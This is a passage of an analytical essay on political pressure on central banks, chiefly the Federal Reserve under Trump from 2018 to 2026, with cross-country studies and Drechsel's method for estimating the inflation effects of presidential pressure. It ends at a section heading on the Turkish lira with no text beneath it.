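Trump had a reasonable economic case for lower interest rates. Inflation was below the Fed's 2 per cent target for most of 2019, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent without pushing inflation up. Fed officials lowered their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment during these years. They had been overestimating it, the opposite of the mistake Orphanides thinks the Fed made in the 1970s, so some of the 2018 rate rises were probably unnecessary.

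### What the tweets did to expected interest rates

Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know whether traders thought the attacks would work. If traders believed the Fed would resist pressure, a tweet demanding lower rates should not change the rates they expected.

Bianchi and colleagues measured expectations of the federal funds rate with federal funds futures, contracts whose payoff depends on the average rate in a given month. The price is 100 minus the rate, so a price of 97.60 implies a rate of about 2.40 per cent. If the price rises to 97.61 just after a tweet, the expected rate has fallen by one basis point. They collected Trump's tweets calling for looser policy, dropped those that coincided with related news, and compared the last trade before each tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it. They also measured the change over a full day.

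The table gives the results from their 2022 revision, in basis points.

| Futures contract | Average per tweet, five minutes | Average per tweet, one day | All tweets added up, five minutes | All tweets added up, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expires before the next FOMC meeting | 0.02 | −0.01 | | |
| Covers the next 1 to 4 meetings | −0.16 | −1.88 | −10 | −64 |
| Covers at least 9 meetings | −0.31 to −0.64 | −2.65 to −2.86 | −27 | −115 |

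The first row is a check. The Fed normally changes rates only at its meetings, so a contract that expires before the next meeting should not move, and it didn't. The average change across all the other contracts was −0.26 basis points per tweet. Since the Fed usually moves in steps of 25 basis points, that is like making a cut about one percentage point more likely. The effect is small, but Bianchi and colleagues found that only five of the fifty most important economic indicators moved expected rates by more. A typical surprise in weekly unemployment claims moved them by 0.04 basis points.

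An early version of the study estimated a total effect of about 10 basis points, and 18.5 basis points at the longest horizon. Roberto Gómez-Cram joined the team for the version published in 2023.

The revision also found that Treasury yields fell within minutes of the tweets, at every maturity up to 30 years. Investors seem to have expected lower short-term rates and more bond purchases by the Fed without much extra inflation. If they had mainly feared that Trump would get his way and cause inflation, long-term yields should have risen, as they did in Turkey in late 2021. But an ordinary bond yield combines the effects of expected short-term rates, bond purchases and inflation, so the fall in yields can't prove this interpretation.

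### Pressure or the trade war?

Trump's trade war with China was also a reason to expect lower interest rates, whether or not the Fed was listening to him. Tariffs hurt investment and growth, and the Fed could respond by cutting rates. Powell explained the July 2019 cut by citing weak growth abroad, trade tensions and low inflation.

The stock market's reaction helps separate these explanations. A new tariff threat should lower both expected interest rates and share prices. After the tweets about the Fed, expected rates fell but share prices rose, as should happen when investors expect easier money. So fear of tariffs probably doesn't explain the five-minute results.

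Other news is a much bigger problem for the one-day results. One of the tweets that moved expectations most came on 23 August 2019, when Trump wrote that the Fed could now "show their stuff". That same day China announced new tariffs on American goods, Powell gave a major speech, and Trump responded to China by raising his own tariffs. A day-long window includes the market's reaction to all of these events, so the one-day total of 64 basis points for the nearer contracts shouldn't be read as the effect of the tweets.

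It is also unclear whether the tweets changed what the Fed did. Traders who expected lower rates after the first ones were wrong for the rest of 2018, when the Fed raised rates three more times. Bianchi and colleagues compared futures prices with the rates the Fed later set and found that, on average, traders' forecasts became more accurate just after a tweet. But rates in 2019 and 2020 ended up lower than traders had expected, partly because of the pandemic, so any news that lowered expected rates would have made forecasts more accurate, whether or not it involved political pressure.

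Their other evidence is a statistical model of monthly data in which the policy rate, output and prices respond to a "tweet shock". After the shock, the policy rate fell by roughly ten times the initial move in futures, while output and prices later rose. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the tweets had an important effect on actual policy. That seems too strong, because the tweets came in the same few years as the trade war and a monthly model has little data to separate their effects.

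William Dudley, a former president of the New York Reserve Bank, argued in August 2019 that the Fed should refuse to cut rates to offset the trade war, because doing so would encourage Trump to escalate it. If he was right, Trump could also get lower rates by damaging the economy, even if the Fed ignored his tweets.

### The campaign of 2025

During his campaign, in August 2024, Trump said that a president should have "at least a say" over interest rates. In January 2025, days after returning to office, he said that he would demand lower ones. In April he wrote that Fed chair Jerome Powell's termination could not come fast enough, then said a few days later that he had no intention of firing him. In July he reportedly showed Republican members of Congress a draft letter dismissing Powell. That month he also visited the Fed's headquarters, where he argued with Powell on camera about the cost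 of renovating the building.

Trump's main argument was now about the government's debts. He wanted a rate of about 1 per cent and said that each point cost the country $360 billion a year. That is 1 per cent of the total debt of about $36 trillion, so the figure would be right only if the Treasury could refinance everything at once. Roughly a third of the debt that the Treasury has sold to investors comes due within a year, and cutting the interest on that third by a point would save closer to $100 billion at first. Savings on longer-term debt depend on bond yields, which the Fed doesn't set. But asking for lower interest rates because the government owes so much is asking for fiscal dominance.

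Trump also used his power to appoint and dismiss officials. In August 2025 a Fed governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned early. Trump replaced her with Stephen Miran, the chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers, who took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning. Miran voted for larger rate cuts than any of his colleagues supported. The same month Trump dismissed the head of the agency that compiles the employment figures, hours after a weak jobs report. She had no role in setting interest rates, but the Fed relies on those figures.

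The Fed cut its rate in September, October and December 2025, to between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent. Hiring had slowed sharply, which gave it a good reason to cut, although inflation was still near 3 per cent. Trump's pressure may explain part of the cuts, but the rate stayed far above the roughly 1 per cent he wanted.

### Lisa Cook

On 25 August 2025 Trump announced he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Joe Biden had appointed in 2022. Her current term runs until 2038, and the law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". Trump cited an accusation of mortgage fraud from Bill Pulte, who led the federal agency that oversees housing finance. Pulte accused Cook of describing two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed, to get cheaper loans. Cook denied fraud, sued and kept working. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 that Trump could not remove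 her while her lawsuit continued.

The administration's case is not frivolous. Its lawyers argued that the president decides what counts as cause, and that someone who regulates banks should be beyond suspicion in her dealings with them. If Cook did lie to a lender, few people would want her in the job, and independence was never meant to protect governors who commit fraud.

The day after the announcement, Trump told his cabinet that he would soon have a majority on the Board, and linked this to lower interest rates. Pulte had also accused several of Trump's other opponents of mortgage offences, including Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. Both facts give reason to doubt that the inquiry into Cook's mortgage was honest. Reuters reported that one document from her lender described the second property as a holiday home, which weakens the accusation but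 does not settle it.

A footnote to the Supreme Court's ruling allowed Trump to try again to remove Cook if she received adequate notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026 he created a committee to investigate her, and his memo said that she "shall" attend its hearing, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members are Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary.

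Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee a façade for a decision already made. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials warned Cook they might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. According to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), the White House moved the hearing from early November to 14 December. Lowell said that she would consider appearing if the panel's membership changed and she had time to study the evidence. He objected in particular to Hassett, who he said had prejudged the case.

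The three members all owe their posts to Trump, who wants her removed, so their recommendation will carry little weight as evidence about her mortgage. It may still matter in court, because Trump is now going through a procedure first. Fernández's government skipped the required consultation before dismissing Redrado, and a judge reinstated him.

### The argument from accountability

Trump's officials have made a broader case against the Fed that doesn't depend on Cook. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued in 2025 that the Fed had put its own independence at risk by buying trillions of dollars of bonds, taking on tasks beyond its mandate and misjudging inflation after the pandemic. The record partly supports him. The Fed did not start raising rates until March 2022, and inflation passed 9 per cent that June. Vice-President JD Vance argued that unelected officials should not set interest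 rates without any input from elected leaders.

On paper, the administration has claimed less authority over the Fed than Vance did. An executive order of February 2025 put independent agencies under closer presidential supervision, including the Fed's regulation of banks, but exempted its monetary policy. Trump's description of his role has varied. In December 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* he was a "smart voice" the Fed should listen to. At the next chairman's swearing-in, Trump said he wanted the new chairman to be "totally independent", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns*.

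A government could act on Bessent's criticism by asking Congress for a narrower mandate, regular outside reviews or limits on bond purchases. These changes would be open and general, and would also bind later presidents. But the accountability argument does little to justify Trump's demands. If the Fed's great failure was letting inflation rise, cutting rates while inflation is above target would not fix it. In Turkey, Çetinkaya was officially dismissed for missing the central bank's targets, but Erdoğan removed him because he would not cut interest rates, and his successor soon did.

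### The investigation of Powell

On 11 January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about the renovation. In a video, he said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. Trump denied knowing about the subpoenas. A criminal case against Powell was bound to look like punishment because the president had spent a year trying to force him out, although the renovation had run well over budget and Congress was entitled to accurate answers about it.

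The Justice Department's investigation backfired. Former Fed chairs condemned it, and Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that considers Fed nominees, said he would oppose all of them until the matter was resolved. The department eventually dropped the investigation. Chairmen normally leave the Board when their term as chairman ends, but Powell stayed on as a governor after his ended in May. According to ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026), this has stopped Trump from nominating another official. The White House had spent months trying to create vacancies, but its actions may have prevented this one.

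### Warsh's Fed

Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former governor and long-standing critic of the Fed, to succeed Powell. In 2025, while Trump was considering him, Warsh suggested that the Fed could lower its rate. That December, Trump agreed in an interview that support for immediate cuts was a test for the job. The choice resembles Nixon's appointment of Burns, and at first it seemed likely to work in the same way.

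The war with Iran then pushed up petrol prices, and consumer inflation reached 4.2 per cent in May 2026, the month Warsh took over. His committee left the policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent in June and July, although nearly half of the Fed's 19 policymakers had signalled in June that they favoured a rise that year. A central banker could defend waiting, since petrol prices were falling again by the start of July after a peace agreement, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026). But Trump also wanted the delay, and investors responded to the July decision by demanding higher long-term interest rates.

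On 16 September the committee raised the rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, its first rise since 2023. The vote was 12 to 0 (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and living costs were a central issue. In Associated Press' *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026), the economist Kristin Forbes said that Warsh cared about his legacy and knew how history judges Fed chairs who give in to political pressure. She must have been thinking partly of Burns's reputation.

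In October, six days before the election, the committee held the rate. Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, wanted another rise. A governor and a Reserve Bank president rarely dissent together (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Nordhaus's theory would predict a pause so close to an election, but it would also have predicted no rise in September. Warsh said that the Fed needed more information, but admitted that inflation was too high and that he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Investors expect another rise at the meeting in the second week of December.

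Warsh also said that some of the committee's meetings would discuss strategy and not decide on rates, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). That may help members think further ahead, but it also gives them fewer scheduled chances to raise rates.

### The telephone calls

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump had been calling Warsh repeatedly, several times within a few days and then not for a while, to ask about subjects such as the war and artificial intelligence. Recent presidents had mostly met Fed chairs in formal, scheduled meetings. One source insisted that Trump had not brought up interest rates with Warsh since the Senate confirmed him (Chinmoy 2026, *Trump Has Called Warsh Repeatedly Since He Became Fed Chair*, a copy of the report).

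Trump said otherwise in September. On the day of the rate rise, he told reporters that he had advised Warsh to vote with the rest of the committee, because Warsh did not have the votes to stop the rise. He denied trying to sway Warsh, saying, "I said, 'Do what you want,'" according to Raw Story's *Mystery swirls over Trump's secret calls with Fed chair* (2026). If his account is true, Trump advised Warsh to vote for an outcome that Trump opposed, and the advice did no harm to policy, but the president and the chairman discussed a vote in private before it happened.

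Warsh's public calendars, which cover May to September, list no contact with Trump. In August, four Democratic senators asked Warsh to say in writing whether he and Trump had spoken. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, said in November that Warsh had never replied. On 3 December, Trump said Warsh had phoned him that morning to praise the economy. The Fed declined to comment, so Trump's account of the call is the only one.

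Trump often makes calls from his own mobile phone, and these calls may never appear in a chairman's calendar or in the presidential schedules that Drechsel used. A future historian using Drechsel's method might therefore conclude that Warsh and Trump rarely spoke, even if they spoke often.

### Does time favour the president?

Jason Furman, an economist who advised Barack Obama, argued early in 2026 that Trump had lost that January's fights with the Fed but could still win in the long run. The investigation of Powell had rallied senators, business leaders and former officials to the Fed, and Powell had responded to it with unusual directness. Removing Powell would not have given Trump control of interest rates, because twelve people vote on them. Furman thought Trump was unlikely to control rates over the next year, and possibly for the rest of his term.

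The slower danger is appointments. A seat on the seven-member Board falls vacant every two years, so a president and a like-minded successor could fill a majority within eight years, or sooner if governors leave early. The Board approves the presidents of the twelve Reserve Banks and can dismiss them. Furman feared that a Democratic president who inherited a Fed full of Republican partisans would appoint partisans too, and that the Fed would then swing with each election. He contrasted the Fed with the European Central Bank, whose president serves a single eight-year term and so has no reason to please anyone in the hope of another, whereas a Fed chairman's four-year term is renewable.

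The Board's makeup is already close to what Furman worried about. When Warsh arrived, Trump had chosen three of the seven governors, Warsh himself and, in his first term, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller. Removing Cook would let Trump choose a fourth, giving his appointees a majority. If she stays, he could still choose a fourth when Powell's term as governor ends in January 2028, a year before Trump leaves office. The Reserve Banks are safer for now, because the Board reappointed almost all of their presidents in December 2025 for terms that run until early 2031. The Senate also has to confirm any new governor, which would be harder for Trump if his opponents controlled it.

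Furman's argument assumes that a president's appointees will do what the president wants. Warsh's first months are evidence against this, as were Matolcsy's last years in Hungary, since both men wanted looser policy until inflation rose. Trump has not turned on Warsh over the September rate rise. He blames the rest of the committee, which he could still change.

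## How common is political pressure, and how much inflation does it cause?

Nixon, Fernández, Orbán, Erdoğan and Trump are famous for interfering with their central banks, so their cases can't show how often other governments do it or what usually follows. Economists have tried to find out by counting reports of pressure around the world, studying why central bank governors leave, and measuring how one president's demands affected American prices.

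### Reports on 118 central banks

The broadest count comes from the economist Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), which tracked 118 central banks in every quarter from 2010 to 2018. It used country reports from two research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. These reports are a better source than newspapers because they cover monetary policy everywhere at regular intervals, while newspapers write far more about some central banks than about others.

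Binder (2019) explained the method in slides with the same title. A text search found every report that mentioned a central bank or monetary policy along with a phrase such as "political interference" or "print money". Binder read these reports, kept more than 500 that were relevant, and noted whether the bank was resisting the pressure or giving in. Binder counted a July 2012 report as resistance because the Bank of Japan was not considering extending its bond purchases despite mounting political demands to do so. Binder counted a June 2014 report as giving in because Turkey's central bank had cut its main rate for the second month running while the government pressed for rapid cuts. A rate cut that follows pressure may still be the right decision, so the "giving in" label depends on the judgement of the analysts who wrote the reports.

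About 10 per cent of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, extended the count to the autumn of 2019 and found that 39 per cent had faced it at least once since 2010. Reported pressure peaked at 14 per cent of banks in the first quarter of 2019. Politicians wanted easier money in 91 per cent of cases and tighter money in 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve was one of six banks that faced demands to tighten, in 2011 and 2012.

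The true share is probably higher, because analysts can't report pressure they never hear about, such as a telephone call. The count also misses governments that don't need to pressure their central banks. The seven banks under pressure most often were those of Angola, Turkey, Argentina, Myanmar, Venezuela, Syria and Japan. Hungary is not on the list, although Orbán and his party chose its whole rate-setting council.

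Legal independence did not prevent pressure. Turkey's central bank scored 0.9 out of 1 on Garriga's index of legal independence, higher than roughly nine in ten banks, yet it faced pressure in 60 per cent of the quarters studied. Across all 118 banks, the legal score and the frequency of pressure were almost unrelated, though Binder noted in a summary for the blog Econbrowser that stronger laws went with slightly less pressure in lower-income countries.

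Legal independence still matters. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found that improvements in central bank independence affect inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, so data covering less than a decade could miss most of the effect. Governments also change the law much less often than they apply pressure. From 2010 to 2012, about 1.5 per cent of central banks lost some legal independence each year. The only loss recorded in 2012 was Argentina's new charter. Binder recorded pressure on Argentina's central bank in 2010, 2011 and 2012, so in this case the pressure began before the law changed.

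Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure and to last longer, even when the bank had reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that pressure damages a bank's credibility, and that when people think the bank might give in next time, they expect more inflation, which itself pushes prices up. This is plausible, but pressure may also accompany inflation without causing much of it. Governments complain most when a central bank raises rates or refuses to cut them, which is often when inflation is already a problem, and analysts may be quicker to write about interference once prices are rising. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by comparing 118 countries.

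### Governors who leave early

Before Binder, economists often measured interference by how frequently a country changed its central bank governor, since anyone can count departures without interpreting a report. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan refined this measure by separating out irregular departures, in which the government interferes with the normal procedure for replacing a governor. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, reports that earlier studies linked frequent changes of governor to political instability and high inflation. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu showed that the link comes from governors whom the government removes early or replaces with its allies, and that routine changes at the end of a term don't raise inflation.

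Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because high inflation can cost a governor the job, as it officially cost Çetinkaya his.

Bolhuis and colleagues tried to solve this problem by closely studying fewer cases, 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. When a governor left early, or news coverage of a change suggested friction or favouritism, all three researchers read the coverage to judge the motive. They classed a change as politically motivated if short-term politics explained either the exit or the choice of successor. They left out personal scandals, so Erkan's resignation in Turkey in 2024 does not count.

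| Central banks | Changes of governor | Politically motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies | 93 | 45 (48%) |
| Advanced economies | 39 | 5 (13%) |
| All | 132 | 50 (38%) |

Governors who left for political reasons had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Bolhuis and colleagues, like Binder, found no link between a central bank's legal independence and how often its governors left for political reasons.

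They then followed each economy for two years after the announcement and compared it with countries where no governor had changed, allowing for recent inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. After a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, more so when the new governor held unorthodox views. The two groups of economies had not been moving in clearly different directions before the announcements, which makes it less likely that the inflation caused the change of governor. But a government may replace a governor because it expects trouble that past data don't yet show.

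Their category is also broad enough to include Argentina's changes of governor under Macri in 2015 and Milei in 2023, although both presidents had promised to end the inflation they inherited. An average that combines those cases with Erdoğan's dismissals is hard to read as the effect of demanding low rates.

### Populist governments

Binder found that the strongest predictor of pressure was a nationalist leader or ruling party. Pressure was also about twice as common under leaders whose speeches scored as populist, though that comparison covers only 32 central banks. Strong electoral competition and checks and balances made pressure less likely.

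Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, asked whether populists also get what they want. They used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports, and treated conflict between governments and central banks as bargaining in which a public fight hurts both sides. A government willing to accept a lot of harm can often make a central bank give way without changing its legal status. In their data, public pressure from populists was associated with lower interest rates and higher inflation, while pressure from other governments was not. Financial markets could deter populists by making the fight more harmful.

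According to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*, the most populist governments got rates only about 30 basis points lower, slightly more than one ordinary rate cut.

Populists seem to prefer pressure and legal change to dismissals. Scheurer and colleagues studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that when populism rose within a country, its central bank's legal independence fell by 4.6 or 11.7 percentage points, depending on the index. But populist governments were no more likely than others to remove a governor early. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissals are visible and alarm investors, and that pressure may make dismissals unnecessary. This fits Orbán, who changed the law and waited for vacancies, much better than it fits Erdoğan.

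### What a president's contacts can and can't show

All these studies compare countries that differ in many other ways. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) avoids that problem by studying only the United States. Drechsel used the presidents' daily schedules from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama to identify more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, 92 per cent of them with the chairman. The average contact lasted 53 minutes. Nixon had 160 contacts in five and a half years, and Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years.

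A contact alone does not prove political pressure. In the Macro Musings interview *Thomas Drechsel on the Effects of Political Pressure*, Drechsel said the two men could have been talking about baseball. A more serious problem is that if contacts rise, rates fall and inflation follows, a recession or an oil shock might explain all three.

Drechsel therefore looked for a period when contacts rose for political reasons, and chose the second half of 1971. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of those two quarters, compared with an average of 3 per quarter since 1933. Nixon's tapes and Burns's journal reveal the political motive. Drechsel cites the FOMC's voting record as evidence that Burns gave in. Between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee chose. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissenting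 votes were for easier policy.

### From contacts to prices

To measure the effects, Drechsel uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several economic series from their own past. His main version has six series: the number of contacts, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the price level, output, government spending and the budget deficit. Leaving out constant terms, the equations are

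$$y_t = A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_8 y_{t-8} + u_t, \qquad u_t = B\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the six series in quarter $t$, and the $A$ terms describe how each series depends on the previous eight quarters of all six. The term $u_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that those quarters don't predict, $\varepsilon_t$ lists the separate shocks behind it, and $B$ describes how much each shock moves each series. The method works in four steps.

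1. Estimate the equations and take the surprises, $u_t$. This already removes any contacts that past inflation or a past recession would explain.
2. Consider what could have caused the surprises. Suppose contacts are far above the prediction in some quarter and the interest rate is a point below it. The president may have pressed the Fed. Or the economy may have turned down, so that the president wanted advice and the Fed cut rates for its own reasons. The data can't choose between these explanations, because many versions of $B$ fit them equally well.
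3. Generate many versions of $B$ and discard those that break two rules. The first rule concerns direction: a pressure shock must raise contacts in the quarter it hits, and must lower the interest rate and raise prices in that quarter and the next. The second comes from history: the pressure shock must explain more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined.
4. Use the surviving versions to trace what a pressure shock does to each series over the following years.

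In the main result, a shock that adds ten contacts in one quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point at first. Prices rise slowly and end up about 4 per cent higher after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, amounts to 17 extra contacts. Multiplying the 4 per cent by 1.7 gives a price level about 7 per cent higher after a decade, or around 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year.

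By the same arithmetic, Nixon's 34 contacts in late 1971 would together have raised prices by about 14 per cent. Prices roughly doubled between 1971 and 1981, so this would account for less than a fifth of the rise. The calculation assumes that every contact involved pressure, which is unlikely.

Neither output nor unemployment changed clearly. Drechsel also ran other versions, which help show where the result comes from. The shocks differ in size, so the contrasts matter more than the exact numbers.

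| Version | Prices after several years | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | About 4% higher | No clear change |
| Pressure that also led to newspaper coverage | More than 8% higher | No clear change |
| Rules about direction only, without 1971 | Near zero, very uncertain | Very uncertain |
| Contacts only, with neither rule | 4% to 5% higher | No clear change |
| Ordinary rate cut, data to 1987 | Back to where they began | About 2% higher after two years |
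| Whatever drove inflation in late 1971 | Only a brief rise | Strong rise |

### How much of the result is built in?

The method assumes some of these effects. Drechsel kept only versions of the model in which pressure lowers interest rates and, in the first two quarters, raises prices, so the model can't be used as evidence for those effects. When he dropped these rules and traced what followed the two quarters of late 1971, he found no clear fall in interest rates, though prices still rose after about two years.

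The lasting rise in prices comes from the history of 1971, not from the rules about direction. With those rules alone, the estimates for prices centre on zero after three quarters. Amy Handlan, an economist at Brown University, discussed an earlier draft at a conference (Handlan 2024, *Discussion*). She thought that prices would not respond so fast and preferred a version that requires them to rise only after a year. Drechsel ran that version too and got a similar result.

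But this means a great deal depends on interpreting late 1971 correctly. In the same months, Nixon froze prices and stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Drechsel responds in the last row of the table. He removed the contacts from the model and looked for a general "1971 inflationary shock", defined as whatever contributed most to inflation in those two quarters. This shock raised output strongly but prices only briefly, so it doesn't look like the pressure shock.

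This test is useful but weaker than it seems, because the freeze was holding prices down in those same quarters. A shock defined by inflation in late 1971 would capture little of any inflation that the freeze postponed until 1973 and 1974, or of the slower effects of a cheaper dollar.

Handlan raised two more rival causes. The first is the 1973 oil embargo. The model might wrongly trace the resulting inflation back to 1971, so Handlan suggested adding a rule that assigns inflation in 1973 to oil. Drechsel has instead added oil prices as a seventh series, and his results barely changed. The second is a possible change in the FOMC's own preferences. Romer and Romer found that at the start of 1972 the committee chose to lower unemployment and accept the risk of inflation. If Burns and his colleagues had come to want that themselves, part of the effect would be due to their preferences rather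 than to Nixon. In the interview, Drechsel accepted that his evidence is circumstantial and that nobody knows whether Burns gave in.

### One president, and one era

To rely less on Nixon, Drechsel added two episodes under President Lyndon Johnson. In late 1965 Johnson summoned the Fed chairman, William McChesney Martin, to his ranch and allegedly assaulted him in a dispute over monetary policy, but Martin reportedly did not give in. In early 1967 the Fed eased, reportedly as part of a deal in which Johnson would get a tax increase through Congress. Martin told Congress two years later that he regretted it. With these episodes included, the effect on prices was about as strong and lasting as before.

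This helps, but Johnson and Nixon governed during the same long build-up of inflation. The effect on prices is also weaker if the data start in 1951, when an agreement with the Treasury gave the Fed formal independence. So part of the main result comes from years when the Fed had less legal protection than it has now. From the late 1980s on, contacts are so rare that Drechsel can't tell whether presidents applied any pressure.

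The estimates are imprecise even for the full period. At several points after the shock, the 68 per cent probability range lies entirely above zero. Economists often report that range when they use this method, but it is a looser standard than the 90 or 95 per cent common elsewhere. A rise in prices is more likely than not, but 7 per cent is a rough midpoint.

The figure also applies only to pressure that works, since a pressure shock by definition lowers interest rates. It doesn't measure the effect of demands that the Fed refuses, and Drechsel's impression was that Powell had refused Trump's during Trump's first term. The contacts wouldn't have revealed that pressure either, because Trump mostly made his demands in public, on Twitter. The chairmen's calendars list 9 contacts with Trump in those four years and 3 with Joe Biden in his term.

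### Does the president at least get a boom?

Lower interest rates normally raise output for a while, but politically driven cuts don't. Handlan explains this with the Barro and Gordon model, in which only surprise inflation puts more people to work. When newspapers report that the president is leaning on the Fed, people expect inflation, and the news has "ruined the surprise". The table offers some support, since prices rose about twice as much when the pressure also led to newspaper coverage. In July 1971 a *New York Times* headline said Nixon and Burns were at odds, so the public could learn of the conflict before the tapes were released.

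The timing is a problem for this explanation. In Drechsel's data, professional economists' inflation expectations start to rise only about three years after the pressure. If inflation was still a surprise in the first two years, output should have risen then. Drechsel mentions other possibilities, such as firms changing their prices more often once they distrust the central bank, or uncertainty holding back spending, but he doesn't test which is right.

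Bolhuis and colleagues did find that growth picked up within two years of a politically motivated change of governor. The change did not lead forecasters to expect larger budget deficits, so looser government spending probably wasn't the reason. Most of their cases are in emerging economies, and a new governor can keep policy loose for longer than a president can keep pressing an old one. Drechsel's output estimates also vary too widely to rule out a modest boom in the United States. A politician who wants easier money before an election therefore has some reason to expect it to raise growth, with most of the inflation coming after the vote.

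## Do markets and inflation expectations give early warning of capture?

Political pressure on a central bank can take years to raise consumer prices, but investors lose money if they notice it late, so market prices could reveal the pressure before official inflation figures do. In practice, most market prices have moved on the day a government dismissed or threatened a governor, and a few moved only after the government had taken control of the central bank.

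### What each signal can show

Breakeven inflation is the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.4 per cent and a linked one yields 2.1 per cent plus inflation, the two pay the same when inflation averages 2.3 per cent. Besides expected inflation, the gap includes a premium for the risk of inflation and another for how easily each bond sells. In late 2008 frightened investors rushed into ordinary American bonds and the ten-year breakeven fell close to zero, although few people expected ten years without inflation.

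Comparing the five-year and ten-year breakevens gives a forward rate for years six to ten. If the five-year breakeven is 2.5 per cent and the ten-year is 2.3, the forward rate is about 2.1. A tariff or an oil shock should mostly affect inflation in the first few years, so a rise in the forward rate is better evidence of doubts about the central bank than a rise in the five-year breakeven.

| Signal | What capture should do to it | What else moves it |
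|---|---|---|
| Short-term yields | Lower them, as investors expect rate cuts | A weakening economy |
| Extra yield on long bonds | Raise it, as investors fear later inflation | Government borrowing |
| Exchange rate | Weaken the currency | Foreign interest rates, wars, trade |
| Default insurance | Make it more expensive | Doubts about public finances |
| Surveys of forecasters | Raise expected inflation, or weaken the expected response to it | Shocks that a good central bank would also ignore |
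| Surveys of households | Raise expected inflation | Food and petrol prices, party loyalty |

A credit default swap insures bonds against default, and its yearly price is given in basis points. At 464 basis points, insuring $100 of bonds costs $4.64 a year. The price is most useful as a warning for countries that borrow in foreign currency. The United States can always repay its debts in dollars that the Fed creates, so inflation could ruin its bondholders without any default.

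Bond yields are hard to interpret on their own. The columnist Verdickt describes research in which bond yields rose and the currency strengthened after a government appointed an independent governor. Higher yields are therefore more worrying when the currency also falls. Governments can also distort yields. Meghan Swiber of Bank of America, quoted by The Edge Singapore, expected the US Treasury to hold down long-term yields by selling fewer long bonds, and recommended betting on higher breakevens instead. Turkey went further in 2022 and made commercial banks buy government bonds.

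### How small an early warning would be

Drechsel estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's would add roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to inflation over ten years. If investors think there is a 10 per cent chance of this, they should add a tenth of that, or 7 basis points, to the ten-year breakeven.

Ordinary news moves yields by more than 7 basis points. On 1 July 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield climbed 12 basis points above the previous day's low after remarks by the Fed's chairman, according to CME Group's *Treasury futures fluctuated as 10 year yields tested new highs* (2026). Breakevens usually move less than yields, but a change of 7 basis points over a few weeks is still unremarkable. If investors lost confidence gradually over a year, a change of that size would average about 0.03 basis points per trading day.

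The same 7 basis points could come from a 1 per cent chance of 7 points of extra inflation every year, which would nearly double prices over the decade. We can't tell from a breakeven alone whether investors see a fairly likely small rise in inflation or a very unlikely large one.

A forward rate covering years six to ten would do somewhat better. If all the extra inflation came in those years, it would amount to 1.4 points a year, and a 10 per cent chance of it would add 14 basis points to the rate. But the forward rate is calculated by doubling the ten-year breakeven and subtracting the five-year one, which also doubles any distortion in the ten-year figure.

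### The lira in 2019 and 2021

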